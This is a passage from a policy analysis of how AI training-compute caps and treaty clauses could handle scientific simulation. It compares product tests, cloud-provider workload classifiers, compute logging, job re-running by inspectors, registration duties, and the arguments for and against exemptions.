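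The word "keep" creates a less obvious gap in the product clause. A company could train a very large model, have it write trillions of tokens of text, delete it and train a smaller model on the text. It could then argue that it never kept the large model's parameters, though much of what the large model learned would carry over to the smaller one. "Use, even once, outside the calculation" would be better wording than "keep", but inspectors still could not tell during a run what the owner would do with the weights afterwards.

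Some of these errors are easier to correct than others. A chemist whose surrogate model falls under the cap by mistake can apply for an exemption, though this may take some months. If a company trains a forbidden model under a science exemption and someone copies the weights, no later ruling can undo the copying. This is a good reason to prefer clauses that err towards restriction, as long as exemptions come quickly. The reason is weaker when a clause wrongly restricts work that people need every day, such as weather forecasting.

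### Cloud providers as classifiers

A clause based on declared use needs somebody to check the declarations. *Governing Through the Cloud* would give the job to the companies that rent out computing power, in four steps:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise.
2. It collects labelled readings from workloads on each configuration, sharing them with other providers where that helps.
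3. It sets simple numerical limits for each type of workload, or trains a classifier, and tests them on the readings.
4. When a customer wants one of these configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity, asks what the work is, compares the answer with the classifier's and investigates doubtful cases.

The paper says providers can probably tell scientific computing from AI by observable properties of the work, but that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer. The best detectors now have error rates somewhat below that on mixed workloads, though their tests included little scientific computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, says power readings cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics without other signals. One signal it mentions is the share of a program's instructions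 that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. Emulating double precision would probably make this signal less reliable, because a chemistry program that does so with the Ozaki scheme consists largely of such instructions.

Of the seven cases, this process would work well for the cosmology simulation and the language model, because the customer's declaration would normally match the readings and a false declaration would be easy to spot. It would work much less well for the robot controller. The solver may perform nearly all the operations, so the company could describe the job as simulation and the readings might support that description. To cover this case, the clause would have to say that a simulation counts as part of training if a network learns from it while it runs.

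Developers might also divide a run among several providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a threshold just above today's models makes this impractical, because the next generation needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would need more than ten large providers. It also recommends that providers record the speed a customer rents as well as the total, to detect training done in instalments. The argument is weaker for a low cap. At 40 per cent of peak speed, about 325 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, while 10²⁶ would require 32,500, and far more providers can supply the smaller number.

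Public supercomputers create a conflict of interest, since Oak Ridge or Livermore would be checking its own scientists. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that an AI company with its own data centres should not escape the rules by treating its use of them as internal. By the same principle, a laboratory would need an outside auditor.

### Logging all of a company's computing

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen proposed a more thorough system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026). Larsen works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development. Under their proposal, each AI company would log every job on its chips, with the owner, type of chip, hours used, code and data. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware was idle. It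 would publish the share of compute in each category and the share left idle, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify the figures. Each report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

The log is for enforcing a limit on the share of computing that goes to capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

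Because this system sorts work by its effect on AI, no one has to decide whether data assimilation is mathematically a form of training. Generating training data counts as capabilities work, so a company that simulated robots to train its controller would have to count the simulator too. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work and that a company might misclassify jobs or use outside computers that the log does not cover.

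Their log would need one more field to work for science, recording whether the results of research jobs, which would include simulations, feed into training. It already records this for the answers a model gives to customers. An auditor could often work it out from the code and data sets listed for each job, but asking directly would be quicker and would show which simulations were worth examining.

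Dean and Larsen believe extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough for a limit on a company's overall share, but not for a cap on single training runs. Six per cent of Frontier's annual node-hours would be enough for about 10²⁵ training operations, ten times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

### Checking a simulation by running it again

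A supercomputing centre could also prove what its machines had run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that operators keep a registry of their workloads and show that enough of their chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. A data centre that both sides trust would rerun part of a declared job to confirm that it happened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that issue a cryptographic receipt for each job. An operator that ran only simulations could combine a month of receipts into one statement that its chips had done no AI work, without revealing the simulations.

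These methods depend on an accurate account of the operations performed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an operator could account for all its declared operations and secretly perform an equal number if inspectors misjudged how efficiently the declared work could run. It proposes that inspectors estimate the best efficiency achievable in practice and help the operator reach it.

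The problem is much worse for scientific machines than for AI data centres. Running a memory-limited simulation on all of Frontier for a day, at its HPCG speed, takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. The machine could do about 4.9 × 10²³ training operations in the same time, roughly 400 times as many. A low operation count therefore proves very little. Inspectors would have to confirm that each simulation needs the hours the operator declared, which they can do by running part of it themselves.

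How much work inspectors need to re-run depends on the size of the hidden run. Suppose an operator trained a model with 10²⁴ operations on Frontier and disguised the work as 100 simulation jobs of about 4,500 node-hours each. If inspectors chose 1 per cent of jobs at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them; if they chose 5 per cent, the chance would be over 99 per cent. Re-running 5 per cent of Frontier's work in full would take about 4 million node-hours a year, more than twice what Frontier-E used, but re-running a tenth of each chosen job would take only 410,000. A hidden run of 10²² operations would fit in a single job, so inspectors checking 5 per cent of jobs would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching it.

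The United States could not run El Capitan's weapons programs in a foreign data centre. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but would require AI hardware to be switched off if inspectors cannot get enough assurance. A government is very unlikely to agree to that for a computer it uses to maintain its nuclear weapons, so a treaty would probably need a negotiated exception for a few named computers.

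### A product test with a separate tally

Combining clauses removes some of these weaknesses. A drafter could join the product test to the generality requirement in the EU and state laws, and require a separate count of simulations that supply training data. For example, the wording might be: "The cap applies to every operation in a process that adjusts the parameters of a general-purpose model; the developer must separately report the operations that produced its private training data."

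This wording gives the desired result in all seven cases. The surrogate and the climate model are exempt because they are narrow. The robot controller is capped, and its simulator counts in full because it runs as part of the training. The laboratory's language model is capped whatever its purpose. For the combustion surrogate described earlier, the laboratory would report 10²¹ operations for training and 2 × 10²³ for simulation as separate totals.

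With a separate tally, somebody who disguised a training run as data generation would have to say what data it produced, and an inspector could ask to see them. If 2 × 10²³ operations had supposedly gone into simulating engines, there should be a large set of results that the inspector could check with another solver. The tally should list data from neural networks separately, and the operations used to generate them should count towards the cap.

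The weak point of this wording is the term "general-purpose", which is hard to apply before a model exists. A developer could declare the model's training data and the kinds of output it will produce, and inspectors could test saved copies during training. These checks would quickly identify a language model as general-purpose, but they might not settle how to classify a large network trained on many branches of physics.

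### Registration in place of exclusion

A law could also exempt nobody but require very little of scientists. MIRI's website version of the treaty partly does this for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Under Article IV, each government reports such runs in its jurisdiction beforehand, and a run is approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can request more time any number of times, though governments may appeal against excessive delays. With a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council, the agency may also presume approval for chosen activities in that range, or allow them above 10²⁴ under supervision.

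A registration duty for all large computation might read: "Before using more than 10²² operations, an operator must register the owner, the program, the expected number of operations and whether the results will train a model." A weather service could register its forecasting system once, update the entry when it changed the program, and simulate a hurricane without waiting 30 days.

This would not create many forms. Even if Frontier ran nothing but 10²²-operation calculations at Frontier-E's speed, it could complete only about 1,400 a year. Registering whole projects would reduce that to a few hundred at most, and projects that apply through INCITE already describe their work and the node-hours they need.

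Registration cannot stop a determined liar, but it makes a lie specific and punishable, and it gives inspectors a list from which to choose jobs to re-run. The main danger is that the registration duty expands. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware monitoring could be used for unreasonable surveillance of legitimate chip users, and a register of all large calculations in a country would interest its rivals and its own security services. A law could limit this danger by fixing what information the register collects and forbidding other uses of it.

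### The case against any exclusion

Opponents of exclusions can argue that evaders can learn from every exemption where to go. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that someone can defeat almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. An exempt laboratory would have such computers. The problem is worse because a company can truthfully write its training in mathematical terms as data assimilation. A limit on all computing would avoid these arguments, because inspectors would only have to count chips and hours.

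Westover and Sheffield (2026) give the idea some support in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They say the simplest robust rule for AI companies would be to count everything a company does as capabilities work. They do not adopt this rule, because they want companies to have computing left for safety research and serving customers, but they consider wrongly counting harmless work much better than missing harmful work. If a single forbidden model could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, even a large loss to science might be worth accepting.

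This argument is persuasive for monitoring but much less so for capping simulations. If inspectors may look at every large machine, an evader gains little from calling a job science, so no institution should be exempt from inspection. Westover and Sheffield weigh the interests of AI companies, which lose some computing power when a rule is too broad. But if a limit of 10²⁴ operations applied to everything a machine did, El Capitan would reach it in a week at its Linpack speed. Governments would probably refuse to sign such a treaty, and then it would not restrain AI companies either.

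### The case that no exclusion is needed

Others would say that a law that defines training properly needs no exemption for simulation. The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU attach their thresholds to models, so they don't need one. Adding one could do harm, because if a statute exempted "climate, physics and chemistry simulations", a court might infer that the statute's limits applied to simulations not on the list, such as those of traffic or epidemics. Companies could also try to claim the exemption by labelling their training as simulation. Simulations are unlikely to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in any case, because none of the five fastest machines on the TOP500 list would do that many 64-bit operations in a year at its Linpack speed.

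The argument is right for laws of this type, and legislators should not add a list of exempt sciences to them. It does not apply to a cap that covers every neural network, as MIRI's would, because such a cap would need either an exemption for narrow scientific models such as AERIS or a requirement that covered models be general. It also does not help with rules that regulate chips, such as the American remote-access rule, which applies to both simulation and training.
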